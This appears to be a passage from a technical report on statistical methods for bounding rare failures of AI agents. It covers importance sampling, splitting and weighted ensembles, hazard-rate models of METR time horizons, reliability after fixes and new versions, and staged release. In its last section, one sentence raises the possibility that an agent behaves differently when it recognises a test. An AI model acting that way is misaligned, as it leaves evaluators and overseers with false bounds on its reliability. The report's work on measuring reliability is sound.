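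The resulting estimates are still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average across these very rare events. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to check whether an agent only just meets a target.

### Reaching a failure in stages

Multilevel splitting breaks one rare event into several more common ones. If a run passes through six stages on the way to failure, and a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next, the failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. A tester could estimate each of those fractions from a few hundred runs. At each stage, the method discards the runs furthest from failure, copies the rest, and varies the copies before measuring again. This requires a score for how close a run is to failing.

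*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies the method to a model's activations instead of its text. It estimates how often a particular token becomes the model's top choice when the input is random, and the score is how far that token is ahead of or behind the highest-scoring other token. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

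Working with activations avoids the search through possible texts, which often found no failures in the rarest cases. However, the method samples from a distribution fitted to real activations, and some of the extreme activations it finds may not correspond to any possible text. Parulekar and Liu describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds.

Weighted ensembles also work in stages, but every token comes from the original model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many replies and pause them at regular checkpoints. They sort the unfinished replies into groups that seem about equally likely to fail, and give each group about the same number of continuations. A group that seems more likely to fail but has few replies gets extra copies, and a crowded group loses some replies. They adjust the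 replies' weights to keep each group's total weight the same, then estimate the probability of failure by adding up the weights of the replies that fail.

Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but the grouping determines how much it varies. In one test, a small story-writing model had a 1.24 in 100,000 chance of continuing a children's story with toxic text. With random groups, 91% of the estimates were zero. The best grouping, based on the model's activations early in the reply and a toxicity score later, needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

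The average of 40 estimates from one of the better groupings was within 1% of the reference value, but the standard deviation of a single estimate was 1.7 times that value. The reference value itself was based on about 13 toxic stories in a million. By the efficiency formula that Liu and colleagues use, Angell and colleagues' method would have needed about 1.6 times as many samples as plain sampling on this prompt. Savings on one set of prompts do not carry over to another.

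Weighted ensembles have an advantage if the definition of failure changes. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, estimates reused from the proposal-based methods were wrong by about 60%, because those methods had concentrated on the original, narrower event. Weighted ensembles guided by activations stayed within about 2%. A company that expects to disagree with its regulator about what counts as a failure might value this flexibility more than a twofold gain in efficiency.

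### Scoring the estimates

Researchers who compare these methods have to choose how to score errors. Squared error barely distinguishes an estimate of zero from one of 1 in 100,000. Comparing logarithms treats a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally, but gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which plain sampling often produces.

Parulekar and Liu propose a family of penalties that stay finite at zero. For a true probability q and an estimate r, the penalty is

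∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, integrated from q to r.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite, and α controls how heavily the rule penalises underestimates relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, errors in either direction receive about the same penalty. At α = 2, ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low receives 4.8 times the penalty of one ten times too high. The rule is "proper" for any α, meaning that a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by reporting their honest estimate.

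The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, multilevel splitting had the lowest penalty in two of the three models and roughly tied with an older method in the third. At α = 2, the older method, which tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events, did better. Underestimates are usually more dangerous than overestimates for a company deciding whether to release an agent, so the ranking at α = 2 is probably more relevant.

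Even the reference values are uncertain at these probabilities. They came from about 4.3 billion random inputs, and a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times among them, so the estimate of its probability would have a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

### Failures the sampler never reaches

The mathematical guarantees behind these methods are narrower than their experimental results may suggest.

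| Method | What the theory guarantees | What rests on experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail forecast | The possible shapes of the extreme tail, under stated conditions | That the ten worst test queries already follow the right shape |
| Importance sampling | The correct average over repeated tests, if the sampler can reach every failure | That one affordable test comes close to the true value |
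| Weighted ensemble | The correct average over repeated tests, for any grouping | That a particular grouping beats plain sampling |
| Multilevel splitting on activations | The correct average in an idealised version, for the fitted distribution | That the fitted distribution matches the real model |

An estimator can be right on average but wrong in almost every test. Suppose the database agent also destroys a record in 10% of foreign-currency refunds, and the company doesn't know about this second weakness. These refunds make up 1 in 500 tasks, which raises the true failure probability to 3 in 10,000. The company's test concentrates on merges and includes these refunds in only 1 in 100,000 runs.

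In 99.7% of such tests, no refund fails, and the company reports a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 8%. In the remaining 0.3%, a single failed refund has a weight of 200 and raises the estimate to nearly 7%. The estimates average exactly 3 in 10,000, the true value, but hardly any single test produces an estimate near it. The usual estimate is a third of the true value, and its small standard error makes it look more accurate than it is.

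Yang and colleagues express the same problem as a formula. Let r be the share of test samples that fail, and let χ² measure how unevenly the proposal has amplified the different ways of failing. The variance of the estimate, relative to p², is then

(1 − r)/(rn) + χ²/(rn).

Increasing r reduces the first term, and the tester can observe r directly. The second term is large when the proposal neglects some kind of failure. Test estimates of this term are least reliable in that case, because the neglected failures don't turn up in the sample. Yang and colleagues conclude that a tester cannot use the observed weights to certify that a proposal has covered every path to failure.

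Long agent runs make this worse because the weight of a reply is a product over all its tokens. If the proposal makes each token on some path to failure just 5% less likely than the real model does, the weight after 200 tokens is about 28,000. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a method that repeatedly edits a completion, accepts or rejects each edit, and can combine samples from several distributions. This method can also miss some kinds of failure. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it found no instances of events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

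Including some ordinary runs, as Kim and colleagues do, limits this problem. If 300 of the company's 3,000 runs come from the operational profile, no failure can have a weight above ten, so a single unexpected failure can't dominate the estimate. But those 300 runs would include a failed foreign-currency refund only about 6% of the time. For failures that the steering does not target, the company can rely only on the ordinary runs, and 300 runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 1%. Steering the other 2,700 runs towards merges gives a precise estimate of a known danger, but the guaranteed bound on unknown ones is ten times weaker than the 0.1% that 3,000 ordinary runs without a failure would give.

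## Failure risk over the length of a task

The methods described so far treat each run as one success or failure, however long it takes. That works when real tasks are about as long as the test tasks. If the company has tested its agent on tasks that take a few minutes and a customer wants it to work for a whole day, the company also needs to know how the risk of failure grows with task length.

### Hazard rates and half-lives

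In survival analysis, the survival curve S(t) is the probability that a run reaches time t without failing. The hazard rate is the rate of failure at time t among runs that have not yet failed. If the hazard rate is a constant λ, an agent that has worked for seven hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as one that has just started, and S(t) is the exponential curve from section four, e^(−λt).

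Let T50 be the task length that the agent completes half the time. Then e^(−λT50) = 1/2, so λ = ln 2/T50, and

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

T50 is a half-life, like that of a radioactive element. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks completes 81% of two-hour tasks. The longest task that the agent completes with probability s is

T50 × ln(1/s)/ln 2.

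| Required success rate | Share of T50 | Task length if T50 is ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 15% | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4% | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.14% | 52 seconds |

An agent that completes half of all ten-hour tasks can therefore be trusted at the 99% level only with tasks of under nine minutes.

### Bounds from hours of testing

The Bayesian version uses the gamma distribution from section four as the prior for λ. If the prior has parameters a and b, and the agent fails k times in a total of T hours, the posterior is a gamma distribution with parameters a + k and b + T. Under a constant hazard, the posterior depends only on the prior, the number of failures and the total time, not on how the company divided that time into runs.

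Suppose the company's 3,000 clean runs lasted six minutes on average, which makes 300 agent-hours. With a prior that is flat in λ (a = 1, b = 0), the 95% credible bound is

ln 20/T = 3.0/300, or about 1% per hour.

This is the rule of three with hours in place of runs. At that hazard rate, the chance of working for eight hours without a failure is e^(−0.08), so the company can be 95% sure that the true chance is at least 92%. Averaged over the whole posterior, the chance is 300/308, or 97%. One failure in the 300 hours would raise the bound on the hazard rate to 1.6% per hour and reduce the lower bound on eight-hour success to 88%. To be 95% sure of at least 99% success over eight hours, the company would need about 2,400 hours without a failure.

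The 92% depends on assuming a constant hazard, because the company's runs lasted only six minutes each. If the company had instead spent almost the same time on 37 successful eight-hour tasks, the exact binomial bound would also have given at least 92%, without any assumption about how the hazard changes during a task. With six-minute runs, the company has to assume that one eight-hour task is no riskier than 80 separate short ones.

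### What has to be true for the hazard to be constant

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, describes a simple mechanism in which a task is a chain of subtasks, the agent must succeed at all of them, and the chance of failing a subtask depends only on that subtask's length. The chance of success is then the same whether we treat an hour's work as one 60-minute task or six 10-minute tasks.

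Each of these assumptions can be wrong. An agent that misreads its instructions usually goes wrong at the start, so one that gets through the first few minutes would be less likely to fail later. An agent that loses track of its earlier work would become more likely to fail as it goes on. The chain also leaves out recovery. If the agent often notices and repairs its mistakes, an error in one subtask no longer has to ruin the task. The hazard could still be constant, but only if unrepaired errors arrived at a steady rate. Finally, all tasks must carry the same risk per hour, and this assumption has caused the most trouble.

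### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on software tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and defined an agent's 50% time horizon as the time experts take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. The company therefore can't compare its 300 agent-hours with a METR horizon unless it knows how long humans would have taken to do the same work.

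METR fits a log-logistic curve to each agent's results,

S(t) = 1/[1 + (t/h)^β],

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how quickly success falls with length. Ord noticed that a constant hazard per human-minute fitted the 2025 data about as well, with one parameter instead of two. It predicts an 80% horizon of 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which is within the noise. Humans did not fit as well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%.

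In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve is

S(t) = exp[−(t/c)^κ],

where c sets the time scale and κ the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls during the task if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for humans.

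For an agent with a ten-hour T50, changing κ from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on 20-hour tasks from 25% to 35%. But it also cuts the 99% horizon from 8.7 minutes to 31 seconds, because with T50 fixed, a hazard that falls over time must start higher.

### A mixture that looks like a falling hazard

A curve fitted across many tasks can show a falling hazard even if the hazard doesn't fall within any of them. This happens, for example, when half of the tasks at every length are easy for the agent, with a constant hazard of 0.02 failures per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.5 failures per hour.

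| Hours | Overall success | Share of hard tasks among survivors | Apparent hazard per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 79% | 38% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 66% | 28% | 0.15 |
| 4 | 53% | 13% | 0.08 |
| 8 | 44% | 2% | 0.03 |

The apparent hazard drops almost ninefold because the agent tends to fail early on hard tasks, leaving mostly easy ones still running. An engineer who mistook this for a real decline might tell a customer that the agent becomes safer after the first few hours of a job. But on a hard task, an agent that reached the eighth hour would be as likely to fail in that hour as it was in the first.

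Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and METR's data suggest that the variation is large. Of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In November 2026, Ruiqi Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the fitted curve cannot always show whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. Zhao assumes that tasks share a hazard with Weibull shape k, multiplied by an unknown factor that differs between tasks. A log-logistic curve with slope β can then come from any k of at least β. If β is below 1, meaning that the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, the hazard within tasks could be falling, constant or rising. Similarly, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. Collecting more tasks makes the curve more precise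 but does not narrow the range of possible k.

### Repeated runs and checkpoints

Running each task twice helps show whether tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In the example, an agent completes both runs of an easy four-hour task 85% of the time and both runs of a hard one 2% of the time, an average of 44%. If all four-hour tasks had the same 53% success rate, both runs would succeed only 28% of the time.

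Zhao uses this to estimate k. In the model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard, that means twice as long, and the 44% for two four-hour runs matches the 44% for one eight-hour run in the table. If two runs of a four-hour task both succeeded as often as one run of a 5.7-hour task, k would be 2 and the hazard would be rising.

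When Zhao applied this method to METR's individual runs, the evidence for a falling hazard disappeared. In the newer of two data releases, nine of the ten models with the longest horizons had 95% intervals that included only rising hazards. But this result held for only three of five models when Zhao compared runs from separate batches, which reduces the risk that a shared fault made them fail together. It held for none of the ten when the analysis was limited to tasks that METR had timed with human testers. The result also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length.

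Even a perfect estimate of k would describe what happens within a task only if the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and proves that violations usually cannot be detected from records of success or failure at the end of a task. If long tasks are harder from the start, the success rate falls faster with task length, just as it would if the hazard rose during each task.

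Records of individual steps can test the assumption. Zhao gave an open model, Qwen3-8B, chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. Each of 100 chains came in a 24-step and a 48-step version with the same first 24 steps. The model got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the difference was 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which made otherwise manageable steps harder.

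The step records also showed that the hazard rose within some of the long chains. If it never rose, the share of runs with all 48 steps right would be at least the average chance of two separate runs both getting the first 24 right. In the first experiment with Qwen3-8B, the share was about 50 percentage points below that minimum. When Zhao gave the model the correct value after step 24 and asked it to complete the remaining steps as a new task, the error rate fell to roughly that of a short chain. A company could try the same approach by splitting a long job at points where someone can verify the intermediate result.

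These were arithmetic exercises rather than agent work, so they prove that the prefix assumption can fail but don't show how often it fails in METR's tasks. To find out, evaluators would have to build tasks of different lengths that begin the same way, and record at fixed checkpoints whether each run is still correct. The company's test can't help because it had no failures, and that result is compatible with a hazard of any shape, as long as the hazard is low enough.

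### From a 50% horizon to 99% reliability

METR added much longer tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If we take the week as a 50% horizon of 40 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of 35 minutes, and a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives two minutes. If the trend continued and those ratios stayed the same, 99% success on week-long tasks would come about 22 months after 50% success under the constant hazard, and about three years after under the Weibull curve.

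A note from METR (2026) on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how much horizon estimates depend on the choice of curve. In the table, the 50% and 80% horizons in the first three rows come from METR's fits, and the last column gives the 99% horizon found by extending each curve.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard log-logistic | 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
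| Log-logistic with one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 2 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 10 min | 8 seconds |
| Constant hazard, for comparison | 12 hours | 3 h 50 min | 10 minutes |

METR's three fits give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.4 and 99% horizons that differ by a factor of about 16. The fit with one slope for all models best predicted results on held-out tasks, though only narrowly. The constant-hazard model is off by a factor of three at the measured 80% horizon, so its ten-minute estimate of the 99% horizon is almost certainly too long. Ord gives an example in which the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic figure, and calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

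A few failures on very easy tasks have a surprisingly large effect on these curves. METR found that if Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have been nine hours instead of 12, even though it would have performed better. The failures make the fitted curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. METR also tried a curve on which the model fails even the easiest tasks 0.5% of the time. That curve has no 99.9% horizon because its success rate never gets that high.

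The 50% horizon is uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR's suite had few tasks hard enough for the model. Excluding the public tasks lowered the estimate from 12 hours to about seven.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The human times can be wrong too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would move the horizons by a factor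 of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

These horizons apply to the kind of task in the suite, mostly software work that a program can score. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

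METR does not report a 99% horizon, explaining that measuring one would require many more very short tasks and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. A company that needs 99% success on eight-hour tasks should therefore test eight-hour tasks instead of extrapolating. By the exact bound in section two, the agent would have to complete 299 different tasks without a failure, which would take about 2,400 hours if it worked the full eight hours on each. The suite that METR (2026) released in January had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more, and completing all of them would show only that an agent's success rate on such tasks is at least 91%.

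## Evidence after a fix or a new model version

One copy of the agent would need 100 days to work through 2,400 hours of eight-hour tasks, and its developer might replace the underlying model several times before then. Strictly, a test result applies only to the version tested. The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of past use as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think this may be too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. Sometimes they do, though, and it is hard to decide how much weight to give the old record. For self-driving cars, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* warns that every software update, equipment change or move into a new area can make past driving data less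 predictive.

### Fixing faults one at a time

Reliability growth models apply when engineers fix the fault behind each failure and continue testing. The models use the times between successive failures to estimate how reliable the program has become. Littlewood and Strigini give an example from the testing of a command and control system.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
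|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time rose nearly twelvefold, while the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold. The ratio of total test time to the mean time to failure achieved so far rose from 22 at the 40th failure to about 70 by the end.

Successive fixes tend to improve reliability less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Suppose an agent has one fault that causes a failure in 1 of 100 runs and ten faults that each cause one in 2,000. The first failure occurs after about 67 runs on average, and probably comes from the most frequent fault. Fixing that fault removes two-thirds of the agent's failures. The next failure then takes another 200 runs on average to appear, and fixing its cause removes only a tenth of the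 remaining failures.

Most growth models also assume that every fix works. Adams, whose IBM data appeared in section one, found that the reliability of some large systems eventually levelled off because a further fix was as likely to do harm as good. The problem may be worse in machine learning, where Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) warn in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that repairs might only move the failure probability up and down, with no lasting improvement.

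Changing an agent's prompt, for example, can alter its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the failure. A fix can also improve one part of a system but make the whole system worse. The agent and checker in section three together fail once in 10,000 runs. If retraining halves the agent's mistakes to 1 in 200 runs, but the remaining mistakes are subtler, so the checker misses 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the combined failure probability rises to 1 in 2,000.

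### Why a fixed failure still counts

Deleting failures from the record after fixing their faults can make an agent look more reliable than it is. A company may want to do this because those failures cannot happen again. Suppose an agent has 500 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100,000 runs, so its failure probability p is 0.5%. In 3,000 runs it fails about 15 times, and the company fixes all 15 faults perfectly. This lowers p only to 0.485%. If the company deleted the 15 failures and reported 2,985 clean runs, its 95% bound would be 0.1%, about a fifth of the true value.

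Test failures remain evidence about undiscovered faults even after the known faults are fixed. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, give no credit for a fix. Faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how often they cause failures, so nobody can say how much removing one has improved reliability.

### How much more testing after a failure

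Littlewood and Wright's work grew out of discussions about a nuclear reactor's protection software. The operator had offered to show with 99% confidence that the software failed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, engineers would have to fix it. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test.

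This ignores the failure as well as the successes before it, so it is less cautious than it sounds. A developer who can start again after each failure will always pass eventually. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 runs on average, and its developer restarts the count after each failure but makes fixes that achieve nothing. The agent will still complete 3,000 successful runs in a row after about 19,000 runs on average, including about 19 failures. The full record would show the true failure rate, but the last 3,000 runs would contain no failures.

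Littlewood and Wright instead keep every run and every failure in the count. Starting from a uniform prior, they calculate how many runs are needed in total for each number of failures.

| Failures so far | Total runs for 99% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000 | Total runs for a 99% chance that the next 46 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
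| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the first rule, software that fails on demand 1,000 needs 5,635 more demands without a failure, a harder test than the original. If it fails on the last demand of the original test, it needs only 2,033 more. The company's own target was 95% confidence in a failure rate of at most 0.1%, which takes about 4,740 runs if one of them fails. If its agent failed on run 500 and the company rewrote the prompt, the agent would need about 4,240 more runs without a failure.

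The second rule is stricter, and Littlewood and Wright prefer it for safety-critical systems. Even if the failure came on the last demand, the rule requires 4,627 more, so each test is always harder than the one before. The rule of succession explains the difference. The first failure doubles the numerator of (x + 1)/(n + 2), so the total number of runs has to double as well.

Both rules assume that a fix leaves the failure probability unchanged. This assumption is pessimistic if the fix worked but optimistic if it introduced a worse fault. Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that their model cannot represent the second case, which is a serious omission for an agent with a new prompt.

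Under worst-case priors, recovery after a failure can also depend on how much detail the company records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Regaining 95% confidence takes roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the assessor counts all errors together, but about 10 trillion if the assessor counts false alarms and missed dangers separately. Without a minimum rate for each type of error, no number of correct decisions is enough, because under the worst-case prior a good monitor might never make the type of error that occurred. An analysis that looks cautious can therefore be too optimistic because the log did not record the type of failure.

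### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers often test several versions and release the one with the best results. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 3,000 runs each, and every version fails on average once in 1,000 runs. There is a 64% chance that at least one version will have no failures in its test. The upper bound on the chosen version's failure rate has to account for all 20 attempts to keep the risk that it is too low at 5%. This doubles the bound from 0.1% to 0.2%.

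A Bayesian assessor should also use the losing candidates' results. Suppose the company believes that all its candidates have the same failure rate, either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and gives the two rates equal prior probability. Based on the winner's clean record alone, the lower rate would have a 94% probability. But if the other 19 candidates all failed at least once, the lower rate is practically impossible, because at that rate about 15 of the 20 would have had clean records. Real candidates differ in reliability, so the losers' failures would be weaker evidence about the winner, but an assessor can't use them at all if the company publishes only the winner's record.

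Selection also distorts results when every candidate has failures. If ten candidates each have a true failure rate of 1 in 300 and each is tested on 3,000 runs, they will average ten failures each. But there is about an even chance that the best one will have five or fewer, making its observed failure rate half the true rate or less. The simplest remedy is to test the selected candidate again on new tasks.

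### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Regulators already accept some arguments based on an older product. US medical device rules offer a simpler route to approval if a new device is substantially equivalent to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before. Littlewood and colleagues expressed this idea as a probability c that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's.

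Suppose the company is 95% sure that the old agent's failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000, and 90% sure that the new agent is no worse. The probability that both are true is then at least 85%. In the worst case, there is a 15% probability that the new agent always fails. Runs of the new agent without failures quickly rule that out.

| Clean runs of the new agent | Worst-case chance that the next run fails, using the old record | Chance from a uniform prior and the new runs alone |
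|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.12% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.03% |

The old agent's record helps a lot in a short test, but the worst-case chance of failure never falls below 0.1%, however long the new agent runs without failing. This is because the stated beliefs allow the old agent to be exactly at its bound and the new one to be exactly as good. The limit disappears if the old system might be perfect. In one of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, with a 50% chance that the old system is perfect and 90% confidence in the improvement, 10,000 runs without failure reduce the worst-case chance of failure to about 1 in 27,000.

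They also explain the warning in section three against reusing the old system's distribution as the new prior. A replacement for a very bad system can be better than its predecessor but still bad, and it is more likely to pass a test than the old system was. In one example with 100,000 failure-free runs, the worst-case chance of failure is about three times the value calculated from the reused prior.

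### Two beliefs that sound the same

An engineer who is "90% sure that the new version is no worse" might mean that the 90% holds however reliable the old version was, or only that it is an average over how reliable the old version might have been. Salako and colleagues show that this difference can matter a great deal.

For example, suppose the company gives a 10% chance that its old agent fails once in 10,000 runs and a 90% chance that it fails once in 1,000. It is also 90% sure that the new agent is no worse than the old one. The old agent then completes 3,000 runs without a failure, which raises the chance of the lower failure rate to 62%. If the company's doubt about the new agent was the same at both rates, it remains 90% sure. But if all of the doubt concerned the lower rate, which is harder to match, its confidence falls to 38% because that rate is now more likely.

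Salako and colleagues found the same effect with the targets for self-driving cars. With no old record, their assessor needed 75.5 million failure-free runs of the new version. A short old record increased this number under every form of the belief they compared, because the worst prior could pair a bad old version with a good new one, so the old version's successes counted against the good new one. Longer records reduced the number in most cases, and records of around 500 million runs reduced it most. With far longer records the number rose without limit, because the worst prior could then pair an excellent old version with a new one that just missed the target.

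Few engineers would believe either pairing. Salako and colleagues recommend treating an absurd worst case as a sign that the assessor has left out a belief the evidence supports. They also warn against trying several versions of that belief and keeping the one that gives the best answer.

### What retraining can justify

The argument that a new version is an improvement is strongest when the only change is an added protection. If a new check can only block dangerous actions, the new version fails dangerously only on tasks where the old version did too. Removing the database agent's permission to delete records is an example. The company can be almost certain that this change did not make deletions more likely, whatever the old deletion rate was.

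Retraining a neural network does not support that argument, because it can change the model's behaviour on any task, including those the old version handled correctly. A better benchmark score shows that the new model succeeds more often on average, but its rare failures might still be more frequent. Testing both versions on the same 3,000 tasks would not settle this either. If the old version fails once in 30,000 runs and the new one fails once in 3,000, the new one still has a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure.

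A developer could instead count how often its past updates made things worse. For ordinary bug fixes, Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a cautious value for c, because programmers succeed more often than they do harm. With that value, the worst-case figure after 300 clean runs in the table above would rise from 0.12% to 0.21%. It is an open question whether even 50% is justified for rare failures after retraining. Answering it would require accurate failure rates for many earlier pairs of models.

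Researchers have started to adapt these methods to vehicles that keep changing. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extended the improvement argument to such vehicles. According to Salako and Muhammad, a 2024 follow-up added prior confidence that the system has no faults, and showed that the old record can help when there is little data from after the change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) combines the old record with weighted evidence from after the change. The change could be a retrained model, a new city or a new season, since driving in autumn and winter may not represent driving in spring and summer. The method reduces the new evidence needed, but its users still have to justify relying on the old record.

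### Releasing in stages

A company that cannot show enough reliability before release can start with a small deployment and use each period of safe operation as evidence to support the next. Under the result from Bishop and colleagues in section five, a clean record supports further operation equal to some multiple, k, of the operation so far. If the fleet grows by the same number of vehicles each month, total operation grows with the square of time, so the guarantee lasts only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long as the fleet has already operated.

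| Prior chance of no faults | Further operation with a 95% chance of no accident | Further time if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times past operation | 0.1 times past time |
| 82% | 1 times | 0.4 times |
| 92% | 5 times | 1.5 times |
| 93% | 10 times | 2.3 times |

The guarantee runs out much sooner if the fleet expands suddenly. In one example, with k = 5, five vehicles operate for two years without an accident. The guarantee would then last another ten years if the fleet stayed the same size, but only ten months if a factory started adding ten vehicles a month. If the factory added three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the guarantee would last more than 15 months.

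Use of software can grow much faster than a fleet of vehicles. Suppose the company's 3,000 failure-free runs came from a 30-day pilot at 100 runs a day, and it is 92% sure that the agent's failure probability is low enough to ignore over the period in question. The pilot then supports another 15,000 runs. If the company releases the agent to all its customers at 100,000 runs a day, it will use up those runs in less than four hours. If use doubles every month, the failure-free record always supports about the next two and a half months of use, however long the agent has run without a failure.

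Small steps do not remove the overall risk. With a 50% prior chance of no faults, the company could follow its 3,000 runs with 600 more, then 720, and so on, reaching a million after 32 steps. Each step, considered on its own, would have at least a 95% chance of finishing without a failure. But the guaranteed chance at the start of completing all 32 without a failure is still only the 51% from section five. Small steps do let the company stop after the first failure, before most customers are using the agent.

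The calculation also assumes that the system and its use stay the same. Pilot customers may give the agent easier work than later customers do, and the old model's record doesn't carry over to a new model unless the company can show that the new one is no worse. If the company replaces its model every four weeks, a pilot at 100 runs a day gives each version only 2,800 runs. The company would do better to keep most customers on the old version until the new one has built up a longer record on a small share of the work.

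## Doubts about the test itself

A longer record helps only if the test measures what the company thinks it does. The test tasks may be easier than the customers' tasks, the grader may miss failures, or the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. In each case, the company can do the arithmetic correctly and still report a bound that is several times too low.

### Tasks that differ from actual use

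As section one showed, an agent's failure probability depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that fails on 0.1% of easy tasks and 5% of hard ones has a failure probability of 0.59% when 90% of the tasks are easy, but 2.55% for a customer whose tasks are half easy and half hard.

If the company recorded the type of each test task, it can correct for this without any new runs. It estimates a failure rate for each type, then averages those rates, weighting each by that type's share of the customer's tasks instead of its share of the test. The corrected estimate is somewhat less precise. If the test had 2,700 easy runs and 300 hard ones, the estimate for this customer would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, almost all of it from the hard runs.

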